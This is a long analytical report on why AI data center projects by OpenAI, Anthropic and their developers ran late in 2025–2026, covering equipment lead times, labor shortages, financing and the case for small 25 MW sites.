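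Inside the data center, the current passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over during a power cut until the backup generators start. Distribution units then divide the power among the racks. The same supply runs the cooling plant.

A late substation transformer can leave a whole campus without grid power, while late chillers idle only the rooms they were meant to cool. At the Nebius data center in New Jersey, missing chillers kept half of the first building idle in the autumn of 2025. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, an executive on the project said late deliveries had added two months to the schedule. That is about a third of the total delay, and late deliveries would account for more of it if the missing chillers were also late.

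### Delivery times in 2026

The transformer figures in the table come from Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*. The others are for the Americas and come from *Supply chain*, an analysis by the construction consultancy Linesight.

| Equipment | Time from order to delivery | If it is late |
|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | Over 12 months for most, over 24 for the largest | The campus, or a large part of it, has no grid power |
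| Switchgear | Mostly 30-40 weeks | The buildings or rooms it feeds have no power |
| Large backup generators | 100-105 weeks | The building can run, but a power cut shuts it down |
| UPS and distribution units | Mostly 30-40 weeks | The racks they feed can't start |
| Cooling plant | About 26-40 weeks | Only the chips with cooling can run |

Other estimates of lead times are longer. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* gives lead times of up to 80 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear, and The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports that some switchgear suppliers have sold nearly all their output through 2028. These are the worst cases, while Linesight's figures describe most of the market.

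The most commonly cited wait for a large transformer is an average of 128 weeks. The Next Web gave this as the current wait in July 2026, but it matches the result of a survey from the second quarter of 2025, which the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie described in *Mind the gap*. At the time of that survey, the wait had just fallen by ten weeks. It may have risen since, because contractors surveyed by S&P Global (2026) said in September that transformer delivery times were still getting longer. Two to three years is a reasonable estimate for a large transformer ordered today.

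A long delivery time doesn't delay a building if the developer orders early enough. To match the 16 months that Abilene's first building took, a developer whose transformer takes 128 weeks would have to order it well before clearing the land:

128 weeks = about 29 months

29 − 16 = 13 months before land clearing, at the latest

The same calculation gives about eight months for a generator that takes 105 weeks to deliver. Developers can wait until construction begins to order most other equipment. The property firm JLL puts the average delivery time for data center equipment at 33 weeks and the construction time for a 50 MW data center at 18 months, according to Connect CRE.

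Knuhtsen and colleagues found that buyers pay a deposit to hold a place in the queue, typically 10% to 15% of the price for on-site power equipment. The deposits favor companies with plenty of cash. A new developer that announces a gigawatt site before it has a tenant or a loan often can't pay the deposit, so its schedule may be unrealistic from the start.

### Why factories haven't caught up

Wood Mackenzie estimated that the United States would be 30% short of the power transformers it needed in 2025, according to Power Magazine. Demand for substation transformers had more than doubled since 2019, partly because utilities were replacing old equipment. Data centers have quickly added to this demand. In October 2026 the manufacturer Hubbell said data center purchases of electrical equipment were up 80% since 2025 (Penrod, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*).

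A new factory takes two or three years to build. Hitachi Energy announced one in Virginia in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028. Ben Boucher, an analyst at Wood Mackenzie, told Channel Dive that some manufacturers also wonder whether the data center boom is a "short-lived bubble". Makers of large gas turbines have been cautious for the same reason.

Knuhtsen and colleagues report quoted delivery times of three to five years for a part of the tap changer, the device that adjusts a transformer's output voltage. Rystad expects a large amount of new transformer manufacturing capacity to open in 2026, led by the United States, but those factories will need the same part and won't help much if it stays scarce.

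### Electricians and other workers

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that each megawatt of data center takes about 5 person-years of skilled labor, including 1,800 hours of electricians' time. In *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, it uses these figures to model the national demand for workers. For a gigawatt, they give:

1,000 MW × 5 = 5,000 person-years

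1,000 MW × 1,800 = 1.8 million electrician-hours, or about 900 electricians working for a year

If construction took two and a half years, the site would need an average of 2,000 workers, including about 360 electricians. It would need far more electricians late in construction, during fit-out, when most of the electrical work happens.

These estimates may be too low. By March 2026 the developer Core Scientific had used more than five million hours of labor on its sites for the neocloud CoreWeave, according to Parameter. That was already more than 4 person-years per megawatt of the sites' planned 590 MW, and only about 200 MW was earning revenue. The electricians' share, less than a fifth of the total, also looks small for a building that consists largely of electrical equipment.

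CSIS estimates that on-site generation adds 6 person-years of labor per megawatt, so a campus with its own power plant could need more than twice as much labor as one on the grid. The increase is probably smaller for fuel cells and small engines, which arrive from the factory largely assembled.

CSIS estimates that AI data centers in the United States will need 63,000 to 140,000 more skilled workers by 2030. For the low figure, it assumes that investment soon falls, as it did after the dot-com boom, and for the high figure, it assumes a change as large as the spread of electricity. For comparison, the US government expects about 81,000 openings for electricians each year across the whole economy. An apprenticeship takes four or five years, so someone who started in 2026 would qualify after most of the Stargate campuses are due to be finished.

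The shortage is likely to be worst where several campuses are under construction at once. Shackelford County is just northeast of Abilene, a city of about 130,000 people. OpenAI's campuses in the two places and Microsoft's beside the original Abilene site have a combined planned capacity of 4.1 GW:

4,100 MW × 5 = 20,500 person-years

If the work were spread evenly from mid-2024 to the end of 2028, it would require about 4,600 workers at any time, not counting those who build the power plants. Many workers have to come from elsewhere. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe inflated wages and on-site housing at Abilene, and Index.vn, citing a Financial Times report, says labor costs at remote sites have risen by as much as 30%. High wages can bring electricians to West Texas, but that leaves fewer for other projects, including other data centers.

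### What the industry blames

Two project executives told the Financial Times in April 2026 that the market was severely short of electricians and pipefitters. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) lists supply chain problems and labor shortages as the most common causes of delay, but doesn't give the number of projects each one delayed. It forecasts that about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year will open on time, whereas 72% of data centers did in the past.

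These sources are good evidence that workers and equipment are hard to find, but weaker evidence of why any one building is late. The Information reported that by November 2025 companies were already blaming one another for late gigawatt sites. A national shortage is a convenient explanation because it isn't any one company's fault.

According to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*, Wood Mackenzie expects most projects that break ground to be finished, because developers have usually secured workers, equipment and money by then. That fits SynMax's finding that most delay comes before land clearing. Shortages may therefore be more likely to postpone the start of projects or raise their cost than to stop work on half-finished buildings.

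### Did Oracle move OpenAI's sites to 2028?

In the best-known report of shortages delaying OpenAI's data centers, Bloomberg said on December 12, 2025 that Oracle had postponed the completion of some of them from 2027 to 2028, largely because labor and materials were short. Bloomberg cited anonymous people familiar with the work and didn't name the sites (Bloomberg Law, *Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028*, 2025; Fortune, 2025).

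Oracle denied the reported delays, telling CNBC that no site it needed to meet its contractual commitments was delayed and that it and OpenAI had agreed on the schedule together, according to Particle News' *Oracle Denies Reported Delays to OpenAI Data Centers After Shares Fall*. Both accounts could be true. A contract may allow more time than a company's own construction plan, so Oracle could have moved its internal dates by a year and still met its commitments to OpenAI.

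Later evidence is inconclusive. Apart from Abilene, Oracle is due to own the computers at four Stargate sites: New Mexico, Shackelford County, Port Washington and Saline Township. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected all four to be finished in late 2028, which fits Bloomberg's report. But Oracle was still promising the first capacity in New Mexico for the first half of 2027 and planned to start using Port Washington later that year. If Oracle moved any dates at those two sites, it probably moved the dates for finishing the campuses rather than for opening the first buildings.

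The data center researcher Jonathan Koomey told Fortune that shortages were a plausible cause and suggested the New Mexico campus as a likely candidate. That campus has had problems, mainly with its pipeline and air permit. At Port Washington, the main problem has been getting approval for the power lines. There is no public evidence that a lack of workers or materials delayed either site, though shortages could still slow both once they have power.

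### Denton: weather, redesign and a possible fire

The causes of the delay in Denton, Texas, are better documented. Core Scientific is converting a bitcoin mine there for CoreWeave and OpenAI. The project was delayed even though the site already had a large power supply and there was no long wait for electricity.

The Denton project had problems before the storms of summer 2025 delayed it by about 60 days. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, Core Scientific had expanded the project by 70 MW, which complicated its permits, and had redesigned it for Nvidia's GB200 chips. They also suspect that a transformer exploded. *Summer weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B* (Wang, 2025) mentions an alleged transformer fire. Neither account confirms the fire, but if it happened, the long wait for a replacement transformer could have made its effects much worse.

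Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) estimates how much of the site was running on each date:

| Date | IT power running |
|---|---|
| May 31, 2025 | 8 MW |
| December 31, 2025 | 67 MW |
| March 2, 2026 | 131 MW |
| July 3, 2026 | 262 MW |

Core Scientific planned to begin delivering capacity to CoreWeave by mid-2025, and the first 8 MW only just met that target. It missed the next target of 250 MW across all its CoreWeave sites by the end of 2025. It was billing for 225 MW in the first quarter of 2026 and 395 MW in the second (Core Scientific, 2026), so it was about three to six months late. The storms can account for two of those months, the permits and redesign probably account for much of the rest, and nobody seems to have blamed a shortage of electricians.

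All seven of the site's original buildings are now running, and an eighth is due by the end of May 2027. In July, Core Scientific said it was "ahead of schedule", but it must have meant a revised schedule.

The delay did little lasting damage to CoreWeave. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to chief executive Michael Intrator, the affected customer, presumably OpenAI, had accepted later delivery and kept the full value of the contract. A year later CoreWeave raised its forecast for 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). OpenAI, however, had to wait until mid-2026 for capacity it could have used months earlier.

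### Were chips the limit?

The delays at OpenAI's sites were mostly in the buildings. If chips had been the main shortage, finished buildings with power should have stood empty while their tenants waited for deliveries. In November 2025, Intrator said the availability of "powered-shell" data centers, which lack only the tenant's equipment, was limiting CoreWeave, according to Quartz's *CoreWeave stock sinks 9% after weak outlook offsets big AI deals*. CoreWeave depends on Nvidia for its chips, so it had some reason not to complain about chip supply in public, but Oracle's deliveries at Abilene also suggest that chips were not the main shortage.

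By December 2025 Oracle had received more than 96,000 Nvidia chips at Abilene, according to Particle News. That was almost exactly enough for the two buildings that were ready, and deliveries rose in 2026 as more buildings opened. Oracle could evidently get many chips once it had buildings ready for them.

A memory shortage is harder to rule out as a cause of the delays. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and memory prices rose steeply from late 2025, which suggests that supply was short. The shortage may have made computers more expensive and left smaller buyers without enough memory. But none of the companies involved has publicly blamed memory for the delays at Abilene, Denton, New Mexico or Port Washington.

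A small site would need relatively few chips. At Abilene's ratio of about 50,000 chips to 103 MW, a site with 25 MW of IT power would take:

25 ÷ 103 × 50,000 = about 12,000 chips

Filling a 25 MW building would take less than a tenth of what Oracle delivered to Abilene in one summer, so a company as large as OpenAI or Anthropic could probably fill one as soon as it had power and cooling.

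## Anthropic's large campuses in Indiana and West Virginia

When CNBC reported the search for small sites, OpenAI had one campus that had missed its deadlines and two with no approved way to get power. Anthropic's biggest campus, by contrast, had passed a gigawatt in the spring, and its most troubled project wasn't due until the end of 2027. Anthropic was still short of computing capacity because its customers' demand had outgrown what it had under long-term contract.

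### New Carlisle, Indiana

Amazon is building a grid-powered campus of 18 buildings for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Cleanview found that work there began at about the same time as at Abilene and that Amazon finished the first 500 MW in June 2025. The table compares the two campuses.

| Milestone | New Carlisle | Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Construction began | Around mid-2024 | June 2024 |
| State in June 2025 | First 500 MW finished | Racks arriving at the first building |
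| State in March 2026 | Just over 1 GW | About 0.3 GW |
| Passed 1 GW | March 2026 | Around November 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate |

Anthropic therefore had a gigawatt campus seven or eight months before OpenAI did. The lead would be longer if Cleanview was counting IT power.

Epoch AI's January forecast for the gigawatt was an outside estimate, and Amazon had not promised that date, so the two-month difference does not count as a delay. No delay at the campus has been documented.

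Cleanview concludes that grid power, "not jet engines, delivered the first gigawatt data center". That is true, but it compares only two campuses, which differ in other ways. Amazon had long experience building data centers, while Crusoe had never built a large one before Abilene. Amazon may also have asked for power early enough to avoid a long wait. Cleanview reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven, and that Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests. A company that asked for a gigawatt today might wait much longer than Amazon did.

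Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Denise Dresser, told employees in a memo that the company had acted faster than Anthropic on computing and had "a real structural advantage". She was probably right about contracts. But in March, Anthropic had over three times as much power at New Carlisle as OpenAI had at Abilene, although OpenAI was also renting a lot of capacity from Microsoft.

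### The Monarch campus in West Virginia

Nscale, the developer of Anthropic's planned site in West Virginia, must persuade lenders that the tenant will pay before it can build, whereas Amazon is rich enough to build a campus without doing so.

In March 2026, Nscale (2026) announced that it was buying the site, the Monarch Compute Campus, where on-site generation could eventually exceed 8 GW. It had also signed a letter of intent to supply Microsoft with 1.35 GW of computing capacity. Such letters are usually non-binding, and Microsoft withdrew over the summer. According to *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (Capelouto, 2026), Microsoft was reviewing its data centers and how much it relied on on-site power. Google also held talks but dropped out after reviewing its computing needs and spending.

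Anthropic then took the first of the three planned buildings. It agreed to pay about $45 billion over six years for 460 MW of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, starting at the end of 2027, according to Kobie (2026) in *Reports: Anthropic signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale*. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* noted that the Norwegian investment company Aker, which owns part of Nscale, confirmed the contract without naming the customer. Anthropic has since listed Nscale among its suppliers in its filings.

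The schedule would be demanding even for a well-funded developer. Anthropic signed in August 2026, 16 months before the end of 2027. Abilene's first building took 16 months from land clearing to full operation, and it has less than a quarter of the power of Monarch's. Monarch also needs its own power plant.

### How a developer's finances can delay a site

A developer has to pay for most of a data center before it receives any rent. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that a typical AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $30 billion for the computers. If Anthropic's 460 MW is IT power, the first building at Monarch would cost:

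Computers: 0.46 × $30 billion = about $14 billion

Everything else: 0.46 × $14 billion = about $6 billion

If the 460 MW is facility power, the total is closer to $14 billion than $20 billion. Either figure is far more than Nscale has. In September it raised $3.36 billion from investors, a little less than it wanted, with $1 billion from Nvidia still to come (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point*). It already had $5.5 billion of debt by November.

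Nscale therefore has to borrow most of the money, and its lenders will look mainly at the tenant's contract. Anthropic's rent would average $7.5 billion a year. Before running costs, that would repay $20 billion in less than three years, so lenders should find the contract attractive.

Anthropic could pay Nscale up to $44.6 billion over four contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026), but the payments depend on Nscale delivering the capacity and keeping it available. If Nscale runs out of money partway through construction, its lenders will have a claim on an unfinished building in West Virginia that earns no rent.

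Nscale disclosed that Anthropic can also withdraw if the financing isn't in place by a set deadline (Dina, 2026, *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’*). 정승필, citing the Financial Times, wrote that Anthropic might have the same right if Nscale missed its deadline for handing over the site. The second condition is probably worse for lenders, because a missed handover would come after Nscale had spent their money, while the first should stop mattering once they agree to lend.

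Lenders can protect themselves by charging more interest, making the developer put in more of its own money, or requiring a guarantee from a richer company. These terms take time to negotiate, and contractors are unlikely to start the expensive work until they know who will pay them. A project can lose months this way even if it has land, permits and a tenant.

Delays also make a project more expensive. Suppose Nscale had borrowed the full $20 billion at 10% interest and the building then opened late:

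$20 billion × 10% ÷ 12 = about $167 million a month

Five months of that would cost more than $800 million, about a quarter of what Nscale raised in September.

Nscale can borrow for smaller projects. On August 31, Nscale (2026) announced about $3 billion in loans for sites in Texas and North Carolina. Both loans received investment-grade ratings, and the company can draw the money in stages. Monarch's first building would need roughly five to seven times as much.

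### Nscale's search for a guarantor

Borrowing became harder in October. 정승필 reported that shares in the neocloud CoreWeave fell 23.6% in a week and some of its bonds traded at distressed prices. Two other companies that build for AI postponed or shelved their stock market listings. Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. Musk had an interest in saying so, because his company SpaceX competes with the neoclouds for Anthropic's business, but the bond prices suggest he was at least partly right.

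On October 29, The Information reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee the value of the Monarch building. Dina wrote that if Nscale stopped making its construction payments, Nvidia would temporarily take over the site and help find a buyer and a new tenant. Lenders would then risk less if Anthropic pulled out. Nvidia would also benefit, because it has invested in Nscale and would sell the chips for the building.

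By mid-November, Nvidia sounded more cautious about supporting neoclouds. According to the industry analyst Nick Patience, it said its support would be "disciplined and selective" and would apply only once a neocloud had its own financing and working capacity. A guarantee on those terms would come too late to help pay for construction. Monarch could be an exception, since The Information described the proposed guarantee as different from those Nvidia had given other neoclouds.

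Nscale wrote in its listing documents, "We will require additional capital to fund our business" (Dina, 2026, *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*). On November 19, Patience wrote that Nscale had yet to find the financing on which the Anthropic contract depends. Even if lenders agreed in December, Nscale would have only about a year to finish and equip the building by the end of 2027. An opening in 2028 therefore looks more likely, although Nscale has not announced a delay.

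In October, Bloomberg reported that the two companies were discussing a second contract, worth $45 billion, for another building at Monarch. Both may have reason to negotiate over a second building before anyone has paid for the first. Anthropic risks little by signing if it pays only for capacity that Nscale delivers, and Nscale could show lenders a bigger contract. They had probably not signed by mid-November, since the $44.6 billion that Patience gave for Anthropic's commitments to Nscale matches the first deal alone.

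### Other suppliers and their deadlines

Another neocloud, Lambda, has already missed a deadline to lease a facility, Patience wrote. Anthropic had a $34.9 billion commitment that depended on the lease, and it may now end the contract. This is the clearest case of an Anthropic supplier missing a date, although the deadline was for signing a lease rather than finishing a building.

Anthropic also has a $50 billion deal with the neocloud Fluidstack, according to Capelouto, and the developer Hut 8 is building one of the sites that Fluidstack will rent. The size of these deals does not show whether the sites are late or on time. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst, Rolfes, who similarly distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that has power and permits and is online. Rolfes thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller AI company because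 it uses so many suppliers.

In an amended prospectus filed on November 2, Anthropic reported total commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of that, or 24%, can be terminated or depends on conditions such as a supplier securing financing, buildings or permits. Anthropic warned that if its suppliers' financing became unavailable or more expensive, capacity might be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

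Only $4.3 billion of the uncertain amount is due by the end of September 2027. Trouble at suppliers like Nscale and Lambda could leave Anthropic short of capacity in 2028, but it can't have caused the 2026 shortage.

### Renting Colossus

The shortage in 2026 came mainly from growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion. To keep up, the company used $5 billion worth of computing capacity on short-term contracts, which it acknowledged "costs significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts. Its total spending on computing and infrastructure was $9.9 billion, or 58 cents for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the previous quarter.

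Most of the short-term capacity probably came from SpaceX. SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors noted that the two amounts match closely but did not say they were the same money.

Renting Colossus 1, in Memphis, had the advantage that SpaceX had already built it. The first agreement covers the two Colossus clusters at $1.25 billion a month and runs from May 2026 until May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Further deals Anthropic signed through October brought the potential total to $120.5 billion through 2029, Forlini reported. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month.

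Kobie mentions a SpaceX deal for up to 300 MW. If that was everything the first $1.25 billion a month paid for, the price was about three times Monarch's:

SpaceX: $1.25 billion × 12 ÷ 300 MW = $50 million per MW per year

Monarch: $45 billion ÷ 6 ÷ 460 MW = about $16 million per MW per year

The real difference is probably smaller, because the 300 MW may leave out the second cluster. But Monarch will have newer chips, which should do more computing per megawatt. Anthropic was evidently willing to pay a lot for capacity it could use in 2026.

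Anthropic could also lose that capacity quickly. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could have all its computers back by the end of May, seven months before Monarch is due. SpaceX has a strong reason not to do this, since the unnamed customer provided more than a third of its revenue. Still, Anthropic would be sensible to look for other capacity that could open in 2027, such as small sites with power already connected.

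The extra capacity did not end the shortage. In a November survey that Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Some of these customers may have used up the allowance they had paid for, so the survey probably overstates the shortage, but the gap between Claude and the other two is large.

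### The generator order

In late September, Anthropic reportedly paid about $3.4 billion to take over orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar gas generators from OnePWR Solutions, a Texas company (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal*, 2026). The price also covers planning and building the installations. The Financial Times broke the story, and neither company has publicly confirmed it. Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, described the deal as the largest purchase of generating equipment by an AI company.

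OnePWR had ordered the generators about two years earlier, before prices rose, but needed outside money to complete the purchase, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $3,4 млрд на газовые генераторы для ЦОД мощностью 1,7 ГВт* (2026). Anthropic had originally planned only to buy electricity from OnePWR. Taking over the orders gave it OnePWR's place in the queue, and the generators should arrive in stages over the next two years, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic斥资34亿美元采购1.7GW燃气发电设备保障数据中心供电* (2026).

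The Tom's Hardware headline *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* may exaggerate the time saved. The largest gas turbines typically have waits of six or seven years, but the engines for the Shackelford County campus had a much shorter wait. The price works out to $2 billion per gigawatt, compared with the roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power that Epoch AI estimates for a whole AI data center.

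The order won't provide much computing capacity soon. Anthropic or its partners still need a site, a gas supply, an air permit and a finished data center before they can use the generators. In New Mexico, the gas supply and the permit have been the main obstacles. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic said that access to electricity limits data center growth in several markets, including the United States, and that new power sources and grid connections can take years. The generators could shorten that wait for campuses that open in 2027 or 2028.

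## How a 20-30 MW site comes online sooner

A company that needs only 25 MW may be able to avoid the long wait for power, because some existing buildings and substations have that much unused capacity. Using power that is already connected accounts for most of the time saved, since a small data center is only somewhat quicker to build than a single building on a large campus.

### Where to find 25 MW

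The fastest option is spare room in a data center that is already running. The land, permits, building and power supply are in place, so the tenant only has to install, connect and test its racks. Jabez Tan described this kind of site when explaining the appeal of small deals to CNBC, but he was reportedly talking about a few megawatts. Spare blocks of 20-30 MW are presumably much rarer. Many older data centers also lack the liquid cooling that Nvidia's densest racks need, and adding it means installing new pipes and pumps in a working building.

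A developer can also convert an old industrial site. According to Bisnow's *The 'Whale Hunting' Era Of Data Center Development May Be Ending*, developers are looking at former factories, steelworks and refineries because these sites already have grid connections. One of these developers, Legacy Investing, increasingly focuses on projects of 20-90 MW. Bitcoin mines are attractive because they have grid connections too. A conversion can avoid the utility's studies and new power lines, but the developer still has to do most of the fit-out. At the Denton bitcoin mine, that work ran months late.

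Factory-built modules save time because a manufacturer assembles the shell, cooling and electrical equipment while other crews prepare the site, then trucks the finished units there. The modules help where electricians are scarce, but they still need a power supply when they arrive.

The slowest option is a new building with a new grid connection, although utilities may process a small request for power faster than a large one. Adam Krupp of the investment firm Wharton Equity Partners told a Bisnow conference that utilities often move requests for 50-80 MW to the top of the queue because they are relieved not to be asked for a gigawatt. Krupp invests in such projects, so he has a reason to be optimistic about them.

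| Route | Already in place | Still to do |
|---|---|---|
| Spare room in a running data center | Land, permits, shell, power, some cooling | Racks, network, testing, perhaps liquid cooling |
| Converted factory or bitcoin mine | Land, grid connection, sometimes a usable shell | Most of the fit-out, some permits |
| Factory-built modules | Nothing on site, but the factory does most of the fit-out | Land, power, permits, foundations |
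| New building | Nothing | Everything, with a smaller grid connection |

Latitude Media reported that four organizations plan to put small data centers beside substations that have unused capacity: the chipmaker Nvidia, the warehouse owner Prologis, the modular builder InfraPartners and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. According to a summary of an article in IEEE Spectrum, the pilot would have about 25 sites of 5-20 MW across five US utilities, with construction starting in late 2026. These sites would be a little smaller than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want.

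Small sites can also open in stages, so a tenant can start using the first few megawatts without waiting for the rest. The newsletter Dirt to Data describes a campus in Columbus, Georgia, where one agreement covered 2 MW, another 10 MW was due by the end of August 2026, and 10 MW more was planned for the fall.

### Crusoe's Spark units

The best-documented modular data centers come from Crusoe, the developer of Abilene. Forbes' *From Gigawatts To Grab-And-Go* (2026) describes each of Crusoe's Spark units as a little larger than a shipping container, with about 1 MW of power. A 25 MW site would need about 25 of them.

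Chase Lochmiller promotes the units as faster to deploy and argues that inference doesn't need a campus like Abilene. According to ServerNews, Spark sites avoid months of planning, construction and negotiation with residents. They could also need smaller construction crews, according to TechSpot. Lochmiller expects to put the units "everywhere", and Crusoe expects most of its own cloud computing to run on them.

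Crusoe told the Wall Street Journal that Spark cuts on-site construction from years to weeks (Dina, 2026). In March, it said it could deliver the units in "as little as three months" (Crusoe, 2026), counted from the customer's order (The Real Deal, 2026). Neither figure includes the time needed to find a site with power.

The only completed project with a published construction time is in Sparks, Nevada, near Reno. It has four Spark units on the campus of the battery recycler Redwood Materials, powered by solar panels and used electric-car batteries. Redwood Materials says it and Crusoe built the power system in just under four months, and it began operating in June 2025. That is close to Crusoe's promise, but the site held only 2,000 chips, according to Energy Connects' *Crusoe, Redwood Partner on Data Center Powered by Used Batteries*, and probably drew about 3 MW.

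Crusoe (2026) reported that the power system was available 99.2% of the time in its first seven months, which means about 41 hours of downtime. With the grid as a backup, Crusoe's cloud service achieved 99.9%, which would be about five hours of downtime over the same period. ESS News' *Second-life EV batteries get tick from US data center operator* describes the system as avoiding the need for a utility connection, but Crusoe still used one as a backup.

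Crusoe and Redwood are expanding the site to 24 units and 20 MW, close to the size of the sites in CNBC's report. Redwood's chief executive, JB Straubel, said the extra computers would use the same energy infrastructure. The system can deliver 12 MW and store 63 MWh, so the batteries would last:

Original site: 63 MWh ÷ 3 MW = 21 hours

Expanded site: 63 MWh ÷ 20 MW = about 3 hours

A battery that lasts three hours, rather than 21, can't run the computers through the night. The expanded site would also need more power than the system can deliver at one time. Unless Redwood adds batteries and solar panels, much of the electricity will have to come from the grid. The Nevada site is good evidence that Crusoe can install a few units quickly, but weaker evidence that it can power a 20 MW site without the grid.

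### How many units Crusoe can make

Crusoe is making Spark units at a factory in Brighton, Colorado. Lochmiller said in September that it could eventually make up to a gigawatt of capacity a year, enough for forty 25 MW sites. In March, however, Crusoe told Forbes that it hoped to make 100 units a year, or about 100 MW, enough for only four sites. Crusoe could build more production lines, but the gigawatt is a long-term ambition and shouldn't count toward supply in 2027.

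Crusoe expected to finish the factory's first units in the third quarter of 2026. It doesn't seem to have announced how many it has made since. Other companies, including Vertiv and Schneider Electric, have sold modular data centers for years, so a buyer doesn't have to wait for Crusoe. Forbes reported that JLL expects annual sales of modular data centers to grow from $11 billion in 2025 to $48 billion in 2030.

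The Spark units Crusoe was selling in March were air-cooled, so they can't hold the kind of racks that Oracle installed at Abilene. Crusoe planned to introduce a liquid-cooled version for denser chips in the second half of the year. Air-cooled chips can still run trained models, but a company that wants the latest hardware would need the liquid-cooled version.

No public report links OpenAI or Anthropic to Spark. In March, Crusoe was selling all the units' capacity through its own cloud service to customers such as the video startup Decart.

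### What a 25 MW site holds

Abilene provides a rough guide to how many chips would fit in a small site. Each building there has about 150 MW of facility power and 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI:

50,000 × 25 ÷ 150 = about 8,300 chips

The earlier estimate of 12,000 chips was for a site with 25 MW of IT power. Here the 25 MW is the power for the whole facility, which leaves about 17 MW for the computers.

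Forty sites of this size would make up a gigawatt and hold about 333,000 chips. Each would have about a sixth of the capacity of one Abilene building. For a company with several gigawatts under contract, one small site matters only if it opens much earlier than the large ones.

Some small sites have more chips per megawatt than larger ones. DeepInfra, which runs AI models for customers, opened a 1.7 MW data center in Toronto with just over a thousand Nvidia chips, according to Dirt to Data. That is about 600 chips per megawatt, compared with 333 at Abilene. The Toronto chips probably each use less power and do less computing, so chip counts alone are a poor way to compare sites.

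### How many months it saves

One megawatt running for one month is a megawatt-month. If a 25 MW site opens 18 months before the campus its tenant is waiting for, the tenant gains:

25 MW × 18 months = 450 MW-months

A three-month delay to one Abilene building costs the same amount:

150 MW × 3 months = 450 MW-months

By this measure, small sites could cover a modest delay. The third and fourth buildings at Abilene were each 80 to 173 days behind the dates in state filings. Two to four small sites, each opening 18 months early, would have made up for the lost capacity.

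Eighteen months is plausible if the large campus is waiting for power. In the earlier hypothetical example, such a campus reached full load in month 32. The table compares it with three kinds of small site that already have power. The three months for a tenant to prepare spare room is an assumption. The other two construction times come from the prefabricated 50 MW project in New Jersey, which took up to 11 months, and from JLL's average of 18 months for a data center of that size. Each site then needs two months to get its chips running.

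| Small site | Full load | Lead if the campus waits for power | Capacity gained | Lead if the campus has power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare room | Month 5 | 27 months | 675 MW-months | 14 months |
| Prefabricated building | Month 13 | 19 months | 475 MW-months | 6 months |
| Conventional building | Month 20 | 12 months | 300 MW-months | None |

In the last column, the campus also has power from the start and reaches full load in month 19. A prefabricated small site would then be only six months ahead, and a conventional one would open a month after the campus. A 25 MW building might take somewhat less time than JLL's average, but the basic result would be the same. Small sites are a good response to the kind of delay OpenAI faces in New Mexico and Wisconsin, but they would have helped much less at Abilene, where fit-out seems to have been the main problem.

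Small sites were also too slow to ease the shortage much in 2026. If Anthropic had signed for spare room in October 2026, it could have had chips running by about March 2027. That would be useful because SpaceX will by then be free to start ending the Colossus agreements. A prefabricated site built at the New Jersey project's pace would have taken until November 2027.

The four-month record in Nevada and the 11 months in New Jersey suggest that 25 MW of new modules would take between six months and a year, assuming power is already available.

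### When the local grid is full

A region can have plenty of electricity while the nearest transformer has no spare capacity. In *Integrating Data Centers at the Edge*, Garg, Long and colleagues modeled a local circuit in the San Francisco area. Homes and businesses on the circuit used about 11 MW at the busiest hour of the year, and its main transformer could handle about 16 MW, which left room for about 5 MW more.

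The researchers then added two data centers, rated at 10 MW and 1 MW. Although they assumed the data centers ran at 60% and 80% of capacity, the circuit's peak rose to 16.5 MW and overloaded the transformer. Replacing equipment like this can take years.

They tested two ways to avoid the upgrade. Dimming lights and adjusting thermostats in nearby buildings cut the peak by only 0.2 MW:

16.5 − 0.2 = 16.3 MW, still above the limit

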